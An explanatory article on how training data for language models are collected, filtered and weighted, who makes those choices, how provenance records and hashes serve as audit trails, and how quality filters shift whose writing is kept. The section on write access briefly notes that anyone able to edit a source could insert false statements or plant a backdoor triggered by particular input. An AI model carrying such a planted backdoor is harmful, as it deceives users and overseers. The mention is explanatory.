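# Who selects training data for machine-learning models, and how provenance metadata can serve as an audit trail

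## What are training data, curation and provenance?

Training data are the examples that developers use to adjust a machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input. Curation is deciding which data to collect, keep, remove, label and weight before training. A curator is any person or organisation whose decisions affect what goes into the training data. Provenance is where an item came from and what people and programs have done to it since. Provenance metadata are records of that history, kept with the item or linked to it.

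Large language models, which run chatbots, are trained on collections of text too big for anyone to read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says these collections usually contain 1 to 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about 80% of them from the web. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a mid-sized model, gives 20.7 trillion. GenLaw, a research initiative on generative AI and law, points out that the people who build such a collection cannot know the content, source and context of each item in it. They choose whole sources, then write rules or train classifiers to accept or reject individual documents.

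### How a model learns from examples

In the first stage of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training seeks to minimise this quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, x_t the token at position t, x_{<t} everything before it, and θ the model's parameters. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is about 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reduces the training procedure to three operations. A forward pass computes the predictions, a gradient calculation finds how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and a weight update moves the parameters slightly in the direction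 that lowers the loss. The formula has no term for truth, authorship or permission. Whichever token comes next in the document counts as the right answer, so the choice of documents matters a great deal.

Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data. Pretraining uses a very large general collection. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. A last group of methods uses ratings. In preference tuning, the developer supplies pairs of answers, one rated better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and a person, another model or a program that checks the result scores each one, so the curator chooses the prompts and the scoring rule more than the text itself.

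The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data and code along with its models. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens, selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and used a further 50 or 100 billion to teach the models to handle long documents. Fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning followed. A few thousand items are a negligible share of the pretraining data, but a person who supplies that many to one of the last stages may be a major contributor to it.

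### The path of one document

The Olmo team published its pipeline with counts, so a reader can follow an imaginary document through it, such as a page about swarming honeybees on a local beekeeping club's website.

Developers first have to find and collect the page, which means deciding which archives to use and up to what date. Like most developers, the Olmo team relied on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team used 104 of the archive's periodic snapshots, with a cut-off of 31 December 2024. Website owners also have some say. For the academic PDFs that the team gathered itself, its crawler obeyed robots.txt, the file in which site owners specify what crawlers should leave alone, and did not bypass paywalls.

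Next, a program cleans the page by removing menus and formatting code and keeping what it identifies as the text. The developer chooses the program, and different programs can keep different text from the same page. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* reports using a different extractor from Olmo's because its developers judged their choice more effective at removing menus and boilerplate.

Filtering removes most documents. The Olmo rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. They removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, contained repeated text or used stock spam phrases, and finally pages that a classifier did not recognise as English. The last rule would remove a Welsh version of the club's page, if it had one. People set every threshold in these rules, but nobody looked at the bee page itself.

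The remaining documents then go through deduplication. Repeated text wastes computation, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that it leads a model to memorise passages. For Olmo, Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies first, which left 12.8 billion documents, then near-copies, which left 9.8 billion, and then long repeated passages inside documents. Curators have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as one, and which of them to keep. Ettinger and colleagues kept the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies. This is a reasonable way to keep the data fresh, but it can obscure where a text came from. If another site copied the club's page under its own header, and the crawler visited that site later, the copy would stay and the original would be removed, along with the address of the people who wrote it.

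A classifier then assigned each remaining document to one of 24 topics, and a quality filter placed it in one of 20 tiers within its topic. To build the quality filter, the team had to supply examples of good text, and it chose collections of chat and question-and-answer data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a more intensive method, in which fine-tuned language models grade each document on factual accuracy, coherence, information density and several other measures.

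Then the developer sets the mixture, meaning how much of each topic and source the model will see. The Olmo team trained many small models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model that predicts test performance from the proportions, and searched for the proportions with the best predicted result. This gave much more weight to pages on science and software. The mixture depends on which tests the team optimises for, and it changed when the team switched to tests of coding or of general questions. Quality tiers also affect how often a page appears. In one illustrative weighting curve, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times, so the bee page might be left out or appear seven times.

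Finally, the training program feeds the text to the model in some order. In Donaghy and colleagues' design, the program joins documents end to end, cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens and sets the order with a random seed. The bee page may share a window with a recipe and a court judgment. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly and continues with the next text.

About 3.15 billion distinct web documents contributed at least one token to the final Olmo mixture, or roughly one in eighty of those that entered the pipeline. When a pipeline deletes the documents it rejects, the reasons for rejecting them are also lost unless someone has kept a log. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), a paper on models for search, describes a pipeline that deleted nothing and instead attached the filter results as metadata to each of about 1.4 billion query-document pairs. Selection took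 place only at training time and kept about 48% of the pairs, so a later user can see what a given filter would have excluded and choose a different threshold.

### Provenance, lineage and audit trail

Metadata are data about data, but only some metadata describe the data's origin, or provenance. An image's size is metadata but not provenance, according to W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), while the photographer's name is both. Australian Research Data Commons' *Data Provenance* (2024) states that provenance should explain who produced the data, when, where, how and why. Typical provenance fields include the creator and the date created.

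Some institutions, including the US Network of the National Library of Medicine in NNLM's *Data Provenance*, use "lineage" as a synonym for provenance. CEOS's *Lineage*, a glossary entry from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, gives a narrower and more useful definition: the "history of processing of a data element". In this sense, lineage is the part of provenance that records which data and processing steps a dataset came from. An audit trail is a record of events in time order. One of the definitions under NIST's *audit trail*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires enough detail to reconstruct the sequence of events from start to result. An audit trail must also resist undetected changes, since a log that its keeper can secretly rewrite is weak evidence against the keeper. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04* reproduces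 a NIST security control that asks organisations to prevent and monitor for unauthorised changes to provenance records.

Suppose the bee page did reach a training set. Its provenance metadata would name the club, the member who wrote the page, the date she wrote it and the day the crawler fetched it. Its lineage would run from the training file back through the scored, deduplicated and extracted versions to one file in a web archive. The audit trail might record that on 3 March an engineer lowered the quality threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, her manager approved the change, and the filter ran again that night and let the page through. A reviewer could learn from the lineage that the page had passed a filter, but would need the audit trail to find out who changed the threshold.

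The most general vocabulary for such records is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a dataset. An activity happens over time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or running software. Named relations connect them: an activity *used* one entity, another entity *wasGeneratedBy* the activity, the activity *wasAssociatedWith* an agent, and one agent *actedOnBehalfOf* another.

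For one of the Olmo datasets, for example, the team took Reddit discussion threads and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite them as multiple-choice questions. In PROV terms, the thread is an entity attributable to the users who wrote it. The rewriting is an activity that used the thread and generated a new entity, the question. GPT-4o mini is a software agent in that activity, and the team that chose the threads and ran the model is another agent. A PROV record of who made the question would therefore correctly list several contributors.

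In W3C's example, a blogger uses provenance records to investigate what looks like an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She traces the article back to the chart, then to the step that grouped the figures by region, and from there to a government dataset and to Derek, who made the chart on behalf of a company. The records come from different organisations, but she can join them because they use the same vocabulary.

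PROV is a format for assertions and has no built-in test of whether they are true. It also leaves open when one thing counts as derived from another. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, filtering uses a document that it rejects, but the resulting dataset does not derive from that document. In PROV, each version of a changing web page is a separate entity, so a record that holds only the page's address does not identify which text the model was trained on.

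### What a hash proves

A hash can settle that. It is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and it changes if the data change. Under SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If a curator records the hash of the bee page on the day of collection, anyone who later holds the text can recompute it and compare. A match shows that the text is the same, on two conditions: the recorded hash is itself safe from tampering, and the method resists deliberate collisions, as SHA-256 does and the older MD5 does not. (MD5 is still adequate for finding accidental duplicates, the use that *DenseOn with the LateOn* makes of it.)

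A match shows only that the text is the same, so if the club's page gave the wrong treatment for a bee disease, an exact copy would still match. A hash also doesn't identify the author or establish when the text first existed, unless someone trustworthy attached a name and a date to it. Sensitivity to small changes makes hashes less useful in curation, because two copies of an article with different footers have unrelated hashes. After the Olmo team used hashes to remove every exact copy, 23% of what remained were near-duplicates.

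Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, extend the idea from a file to a whole training run. Rerunning the same recipe ordinarily yields slightly different parameters, because different chips add numbers in different orders. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits. Gensyn's software fixes the order, so that any step gives identical results on different machines, and the full run ends in a single hash. Donaghy and colleagues write that this hash "definitively proves" that the developers trained the model as declared. However, the proof covers only the steps that auditors have collectively replayed, since replaying the whole run on one ordinary machine is infeasible. The method gives a strong guarantee against undisclosed data, but it doesn't protect against harmful data in the declared set, because the replay would reproduce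 the harm exactly.

### Write access and read access

Write access to a source is the ability to change it. The club's webmaster has it, and so do anyone who can edit a Wikipedia article, a contractor who writes answers for fine-tuning, and an engineer who can alter files or filter settings inside the laboratory. A person with write access could change the model's behaviour by inserting false statements, slanting the coverage of a topic, or planting a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

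Read access is the ability to see the data, and its risk is disclosure. Training collections contain things that their subjects never meant to publish. When the Olmo team prepared its PDFs, it looked for documents with sensitive personal information and removed the types that weren't meant for the public. A conference paper with an author's name and employer could stay, but a bank statement with the same details had to go. This step removed 4.9% of the documents then in the pool. Fine-tuning data can also be commercially sensitive, since they show competitors what a developer is trying to teach a model. Read access can extend to users of the finished model. GenLaw notes that generative models have reproduced contact details and API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services.

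Many people have both kinds of access, but the safeguards differ. A hash can later reveal that a file was altered, but not that it was leaked, because copying a file doesn't change it. Only a log of who opened the file would help with a leak. Another definition in NIST's glossary describes an audit trail as this kind of log, a record of who has accessed a system and what they did there. The two questions to ask about any item in a training set, then, are who added it and whether anyone could later find out.

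## Who decides what a model is trained on?

A page reaches a model only if a series of people let it through. The website owner can block the crawler, the crawler's operator may never send it to the page, and a dataset builder may write a rule that deletes the page. Early decisions limit everyone who comes later, since a laboratory can't select a page that nobody fetched. Later curators have less to choose from, but each item they choose often has more influence, because many of them supply data for the last stages of training, which are small. The table lists everyone involved, roughly in the order in which their decisions take effect.

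| Curator | What they decide | What they can see | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website owner | Which crawlers to admit | Visits to the site, but not later uses of the text | Operators who ignore the request; anyone who republishes the page |
| Crawler operator | Which pages to visit, and how often | Every page the crawler fetches | Owners who block the crawler; builders who discard its pages |
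| Dataset builder | Which archives and filter rules to use | The whole dataset, though in practice only samples | The employer's lawyers; laboratories that filter again |
| Laboratory data team | Final sources, proportions and repeats | Everything the laboratory has collected | Managers and lawyers |
| Filter labeller | Which examples count as good | The pages in front of them | The team that sets the filter's threshold |
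| Data vendor and its experts | Who writes the examples, and what they write | The client's instructions and their own work | The client, who can reject the work |
| Licensor | Which archive to offer, and on what terms | Its own archive and the contract | Courts; the laboratory, which may leave the material out |
| Chatbot user | Whether to leave training switched on | Their own conversations | The laboratory, which sets the default and picks the chats |

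### Website owners and crawler operators

A site owner can set different rules in robots.txt for different crawlers, so a newspaper can allow Google's search crawler and ask OpenAI's to stay out. Crawlers can ignore these rules, so to enforce them the owner has to make the server refuse the connection, which works only if the server can recognise the crawler.

Restrictions spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led from MIT, measured them in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), using C4, a cleaned English dataset Google made from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Within about a year, robots.txt files had put roughly 5% of C4's tokens entirely off limits, but 28% of its most actively maintained and important sources. This difference suggests that a crawler that obeys the rules loses well-kept sites faster than neglected ones. Terms of service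 restricted crawling for 45% of the dataset. MIT Media Lab's *The Data That Powers AI Is Disappearing Fast* describes this as a supply drying up. However, owners' refusals only affect new crawling, so a developer who already holds the 2019 copy still has the text.

In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Many site owners now block these crawlers without having decided to, and Cloudflare itself now helps decide what models are trained on.

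Crawler operators also have to choose, because no crawler can fetch everything. The most important is Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected billions of pages since 2008. It gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to all the others:

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

Here d(y,x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from site y to site x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, and a site two links away adds a half. A beekeeping club with five links from other clubs will score lower than a university with thousands, even if the club knows more about bees. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) cites research on crawlers in which such choices favoured older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't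 know how those companies find or rank pages.

Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, notes in an explainer on generative AI that Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech because researchers may want to study it. That policy is sensible for an archive, but it leaves cleaning the text to whoever uses it next.

### Dataset builders

Developers often prefer a version of Common Crawl that somebody else has already filtered, and C4 is one of the most popular. Its builders kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped any page with a curly bracket, assuming it contained code, and any page with a word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" terms.

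For *The social construction of datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford asked the makers of C4 and other datasets how they had made such choices. They interviewed 18 dataset creators remotely between July and September 2022, for about an hour each. They began with the most cited datasets and found other participants through personal contacts and referrals. The datasets ranged from Common Crawl and LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned images, to videos of people assembling IKEA furniture. They then coded the transcripts for recurring themes and compared them with the datasets' documentation.

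The creators described working under pressure. The maker of the IKEA dataset wanted a balance of men and women but needed to keep all the footage, so men are overrepresented. The makers of TweetEval, a set of tests built from tweets, didn't check the component datasets for bias because most had already been published. At Common Crawl, only one engineer had the technical skills to collect and release the data, and he chose tasks he could finish quickly. An anonymous C4 creator recalled looking for the fastest way to satisfy the constraints; nobody on the nine-person team regarded the dataset as their main job. Orr (2026) calls such processes "iterative and ad hoc" and complains that the documentation later presents them as a tidy sequence.

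The C4 team used the list of obscene words unaltered because, one member said, editing it would have meant imposing the team's own beliefs. But using it unaltered still imposed the beliefs of whoever wrote it, and the filter removed health pages for gay and transgender readers along with pornography. The same member later called the filter "very poor and boneheaded", but had expected it to do little harm to the model's test scores because most of the tests didn't mention sex.

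Company lawyers could overrule dataset builders, though they rarely looked at the data. Google's legal department refused to let the C4 team publish the dataset and allowed only instructions for rebuilding it. According to C4's creator, Google didn't want to be seen declaring some web content better than the rest. Other builders had to publish links to images instead of the images themselves, which let the people who had posted the images take them down.

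These interviews are good evidence about public datasets but weaker evidence about the leading laboratories. Most participants worked at universities and non-profits, private-sector employees were generally reluctant to talk, and the interviews took place before the boom that followed ChatGPT. A laboratory that can spend millions of dollars on one archive also has less reason to keep bad footage. Still, public data do enter companies. The creator of a dataset of Amazon reviews told Orr and Crawford that Amazon employees had asked him about it, and he supposed they used it while waiting for permission to use Amazon's own data.

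Newer research covers a wider range of curators. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) draws on 30 interviews and sorts the challenges by stage of work. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) follows Tattle, a civic technology organisation that makes datasets about hate speech and online abuse. Its lead author spent eight months with the group, interviewed 12 contributors and staff, and helped it write principles for paying contributors and governing the data. The lead author was therefore partly studying their own work, but the case is a useful contrast because contributors to most web datasets have no say in payment or governance.

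### Curators who don't know that they are curators

In 2019 OpenAI used Reddit's voters as a quality filter for the training data of GPT-2, an early large language model. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI gathered pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. The 45 million links yielded slightly over 8 million documents. A few Reddit users could therefore put a beekeeping club's page about swarming honeybees into the corpus by upvoting a post that linked to it.

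The voters saw a headline, other people's comments and perhaps the page itself. They could hardly have known that their votes would help select a training set. They voted for what they found funny, interesting or agreeable, and OpenAI treated those votes as a sign of quality. OpenAI also overruled them by removing every Wikipedia page, however popular, because Wikipedia text appeared in many of the tests it wanted to run.

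Reddit users' votes then influenced the selection of pages those users had never seen. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained to recognise documents whose wording resembled that of the Reddit-linked pages and a few other trusted collections. Mozilla lists Reddit links and Wikipedia articles as typical reference sets for this kind of filter.

Photographers have been curators in the same sense. The makers of YFCC100M, a dataset of Flickr photographs and videos, told Orr and Crawford that the dataset could be published because uploaders had chosen Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse on stated conditions. The uploaders had decided to share their work, but few had known about machine learning datasets, let alone agreed to have their work included in one.

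### Laboratory data teams and filter labellers

A laboratory's data team chooses among public datasets and adds private ones. Orr reports that OpenAI's public summary lists internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but that copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is in the data. The company's own data team can open any file but can't read them all.

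Quality filters learn from labeled examples, and increasingly a model does the labeling. To build FineWeb-Edu, a web dataset released in 2024, the company Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 grade roughly half a million pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a small classifier to imitate those grades and kept pages that scored at least 3. Hugging Face remained in charge because it wrote the grading instructions and set the cut-off, but a preference that Llama 3 had picked up from its own training data could now affect what a different model would learn.

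Human labellers have a similarly limited role. In Mozilla's account, "builders" decide what a model should be good at and write the instructions, while "data workers" write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. A worker who disagrees with the instructions can leave or mislabel data, but has no regular way to change them.

### Experts for hire

Laboratories buy much of this work from data vendors. Mercor, a San Francisco company whose clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recruits doctors, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train models. It hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, a digest of Wall Street Journal reporting in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the company was in talks that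 would double its valuation, even though it had lost Meta's business because of a data breach.

An expert who writes an example answer about drug doses affects a chatbot more directly than almost anyone who writes a web page. Yet Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, drawing on New York Magazine, says that Mercor doesn't tell its contractors whose model they are training. The contractors know that they are curators, but they can't know whether another reviewer will reverse their judgement.

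Vendors have also begun to sell "reinforcement-learning gyms", simulated workplaces with mailboxes and documents in which a model attempts office tasks and receives a score. One vendor, Micro1, has built a mock holding company for this purpose. Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that Anthropic's leaders discussed spending up to $1 billion on such environments.

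### The sale of old messages

Builders of these gyms want records of real work, and companies that are closing have them. An archive might hold a complaint that an employee can't log in, the engineers' chat about the cause, the email with the answer, and the change to the code. Together, these records show how people solved the problem, which public web pages rarely do.

SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, opened a marketplace called Asset Hub in April 2026. It announced that startups could sell source code immediately and that sales of email, Slack messages and documents were a trial. SimpleClosure had arranged nearly 100 deals in the previous year, with payouts of $10,000 to $100,000, according to Jacobs. Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* puts the total recovered at just over $1 million, so if both sets of figures are right,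 most payouts were near the bottom of the range. Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals by October, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for his cryptocurrency startup's code and was waiting for perhaps $15,000 more for its workspace data.

Other sellers were paid more. The video-captioning company cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of records, according to Forbes, as quoted in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says that Protege, which checks whether companies' data are fit to sell, handled at least $100 million in deals in 2026 by August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. It also reports that Mercor offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000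 for its internal messages and files eight days after Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, and that the founder refused. If founders with money tend to refuse such offers while founders with unpaid bills accept them, models will learn office work disproportionately from companies that failed. Whether this matters and how valuable the data are remain unknown, since no company has published a test comparing real archives with the alternatives.

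The largest sale came from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction in August with a bid of $10 million, against $7.5 million from Mercor. IBTimes UK's *Flight Attendants' Union Objects to Google's Purchase of Spirit Airlines' Employee Data* lists about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and 516 code repositories, with some employee records going back to 1986. By that count, Google's bid comes to less than two cents a message. The true number may be larger, since SmarterArticles' blog post *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a November court filing that lists about 1.9 billion emails.

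### Who consented?

When a startup's data is sold, the founder or company agrees to the sale, mostly without the agreement of the people who wrote the messages. Arab48's *بعد إغلاقها* (2026) explains that SimpleClosure's terms require the seller to declare that it owns the data or has the right to sell them, and that it has sent the notices and obtained the consents that the law requires from employees, contractors, customers and suppliers. This declaration lets the buyer blame the seller if it proves false, but it isn't evidence that anyone asked the employees. American employers may not always need to ask. Experts in Black Enterprise's *Google Bid $10M For Spirit Airlines Data, Employee Privacy Concerns Raised* (2026) say that employers can generally keep and use messages on company systems, subject to their own policies and privacy law.

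In the Spirit case, about 17,000 former employees had some influence through their unions. The agreement excluded passenger profiles and loyalty records from the start, but it included payroll records, timecards and internal communications. The flight attendants' union objected to this difference. Hindustan Times' *Spirit Flight Attendants Fight Google’s Data Bid for AI* reports that the union also argued that removing names hides only who a record is about and leaves its contents just as confidential. This seems right, since everyone who was at a disciplinary hearing may recognise a record of it even without names.

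*Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* (Koo, 2026) reports that the unions withdrew their objections in November after winning tighter limits. Google agreed to remove identifying details more strictly, and the sale would exclude health and medical information. CNA's *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google* reports that Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November, after a court-appointed privacy ombudsman had recommended approval and more than 120 lawmakers had raised concerns. The employees could bargain collectively over the terms, which a startup's staff usually can't do, but they had no individual right to withhold their messages. People outside the company who had written to Spirit's staff had no representative comparable to a union.

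European law may be stricter. In *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, Constantin (2026) describes informal talks at SpaceX about regularly buying such records, and argues that a defunct company in Europe can't sell data it never had the right to use in this way.

### Licensors and users

A licensor keeps its data and sells permission to use a copy. In June 2026 Google emailed some Android developers, inviting them to license the code behind their apps, including abandoned projects. According to SmarterArticles, Google promised in the email that developers would keep their intellectual property, but mentioned artificial intelligence only on a linked page. A developer who read only the email could have selected training data while thinking she was helping to improve programming tools.

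Content is often licensed by someone other than its author. In 2024, for example, Reddit decided to license its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year. Users could delete a post, but doing so doesn't retrieve a copy that a buyer has already used.

Chatbot users make a smaller decision of the same kind. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats unless they switched the setting off, and would keep the chats of those who allowed it for up to five years. The default matters because many people never open their settings. A user can also include others without meaning to: if she pastes in a colleague's email and asks for a polite reply, the colleague has no setting to switch off.

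### Models built inside an institution

A hospital that trains a model on its own records has far fewer curators, and most of them made their selections years earlier for other purposes. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang et al., 2023) describes a model trained on about 4 billion words of clinical notes from the NYU Langone hospitals in New York. Doctors, rather than website owners or Reddit voters, decided what to write in those notes, which cover only patients who came to those hospitals.

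Such records are also filtered before a data team sees them. Clinical coders translate notes into standard diagnosis codes, often for billing, so a problem that doesn't affect the bill may get no code. The coders don't know how a data team will later propose to use the records. Hospitals then remove old files under retention rules; those in England, for example, generally keep adult records for eight years after the last treatment. Finally, an access committee reads the team's proposal, usually without seeing the records. It may refuse the proposal, or release the coded fields and withhold the free text because names are hard to remove from it.

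The institution has an advantage over a web crawler because its systems normally log who made an entry and when. But good records can't make up for missing cases. A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan has repayment histories only for the applicants it accepted. Its former loan officers chose the training data each time they turned somebody down, and no later filter can recover whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

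## How do curation choices change what a model learns?

Data can be filtered unintentionally, as when a bank has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted. People who build web datasets filter them deliberately, and some quality filters discard more than 90% of the text they score. Researchers have studied the consequences by examining which pages a filter removes, and by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results.

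### How a quality filter works

To build a quality filter, a developer chooses reference texts as examples of good writing. She then trains a classifier to distinguish those texts from ordinary web pages, using features such as the words each page contains. The classifier scores each new page, often between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps the pages that score above a threshold. Nobody has to define quality, because a page scores well if it resembles the reference texts. That resemblance may be in subject, length or tone rather than accuracy.

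For GPT-3's filter, the reference texts included the Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and a collection of books, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. There was no fixed threshold. For each page, a program drew a random number X from a Pareto distribution, which mostly yields small numbers and occasionally a large one. It kept the page if X was greater than 1 − s, where s is the page's score. A parameter, α, sets how rare the large numbers are. OpenAI chose α = 9, and the chance of keeping a page then works out as

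$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

A page with a score of 1 was certain to be kept. The chance was 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5, and about one in 500 for 0. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some unlike the reference texts.

The builders of the Pile, an open dataset, made their own version of this filter and found that α = 9 would keep about 6% of the Common Crawl text. *The Pile* (2021) explains that they instead used α = 3, which keeps 24%, to get the amount of text they needed. They therefore chose how strict the filter was based on the desired size of the dataset rather than a judgement about quality.

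FineWeb-Edu's filter, which imitates Llama 3's grades, keeps only pages that score at least 3 out of 5. It removed about 92% of the original text, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a model that used the dataset. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a competing dataset, reports that the filter reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, about four times as much. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Hugging Face trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on data filtered at several thresholds and chose the threshold that produced the best average test score. The filter raised the share of pages about education and history and lowered the share about business, law and entertainment. For example, a beekeeping club's explanation of why bees swarm might pass, but its notice about a summer barbecue probably wouldn't.

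Dataset builders disagree about whether to filter documents with classifiers. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several automatic filters, got the best results from a simple word-based classifier, and used it to keep only the top 10% of documents. For another open dataset, *Dolma* (2024) accepted earlier arguments against model-based filters and used rules instead. One of these, a punctuation rule borrowed from C4, did better on its own than C4's full set of rules.

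A stricter filter doesn't always produce a better model. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Gao applied the type of filtering rule used for GPT-3 with different values of α and built a 40-gigabyte training set for each value. Aggressive filtering made the models worse at later tasks. Since the training sets were all the same size, a shortage of text can't explain the decline.

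### How a filter changes a group's share

Filters can shrink a minority's share of the data even if nobody mentions the minority in the rules. Suppose that 90% of pages come from group A and 10% from group B, and that 30% of A's pages pass the filter but only 10% of B's do. Of 1,000 pages, 270 from A and 10 from B remain. B's share has fallen from 10% to about 3.6%:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.90 \times 0.30 + 0.10 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.01}{0.28} \approx 3.6\%$$

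If the two groups had passed at the same rate, B would have kept its 10% share however strict the filter was. Pipelines usually apply several filters in a row, and the differences in pass rates multiply. A second filter with the same rates would leave 81 pages from A and one from B, reducing B's share to 1.2%.

### Whose pages do filters remove?

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. School newspapers serve similar purposes everywhere, and census data show how wealthy, educated and urban each school's area is.

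Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. On a 100-point scale, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a one-point rise, and entirely urban counties differed from entirely rural ones by about seven points. Together, the school and neighbourhood features explained only 14% of the variation between schools. However, small differences in score can matter under a rule like GPT-3's. A page with a score of 0.8 has a 19% chance of being kept, less than half the chance of a page with 0.9.

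Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. The main comparison of schools didn't control for topic, so some of the gap between rich and poor areas may reflect what students chose to write about, though the filter removes low-scoring articles whatever the cause.

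Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other judgements of quality. Articles from factually reliable news outlets scored no higher than articles from unreliable ones. In an English exam for foreign learners, the filter's scores had little relation to the examiners' marks (a correlation of 0.12) but varied greatly with the essay question. The filter scored essays about advertising far higher than essays about whether to travel in a group. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction.

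*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study that covered more kinds of writer. The team collected 10.3 million websites with a page about their creators and used those pages to identify the creators' interests, occupations and countries. They then ran six quality filters and four English-detection filters on another page from each site. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under a GPT-3-type filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and about 24% of estate agents'. Keeping only the top-scoring tenth kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. Under a filter based on Wikipedia alone, composers' and sopranos' pages scored especially high and wedding planners' scored low. A developer who changes a filter's reference texts therefore changes which occupations the training data covers.

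Some of the results contradict the idea that filters simply reproduce social status. Lucy and colleagues expected filters to favour organisations' pages over individuals' because organisations can afford editors, but nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often, even within the same topic. Pages from richer countries didn't score significantly higher than pages from poorer ones. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations did score higher, though the relationship was weak. The clearest geographical effect came from the English detectors, one of which removed pages associated with East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others contained product or place names that the detector didn't recognise as English. Lucy and colleagues point out that exclusion isn't always a loss for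 writers, some of whom may not want a company to train on their work.

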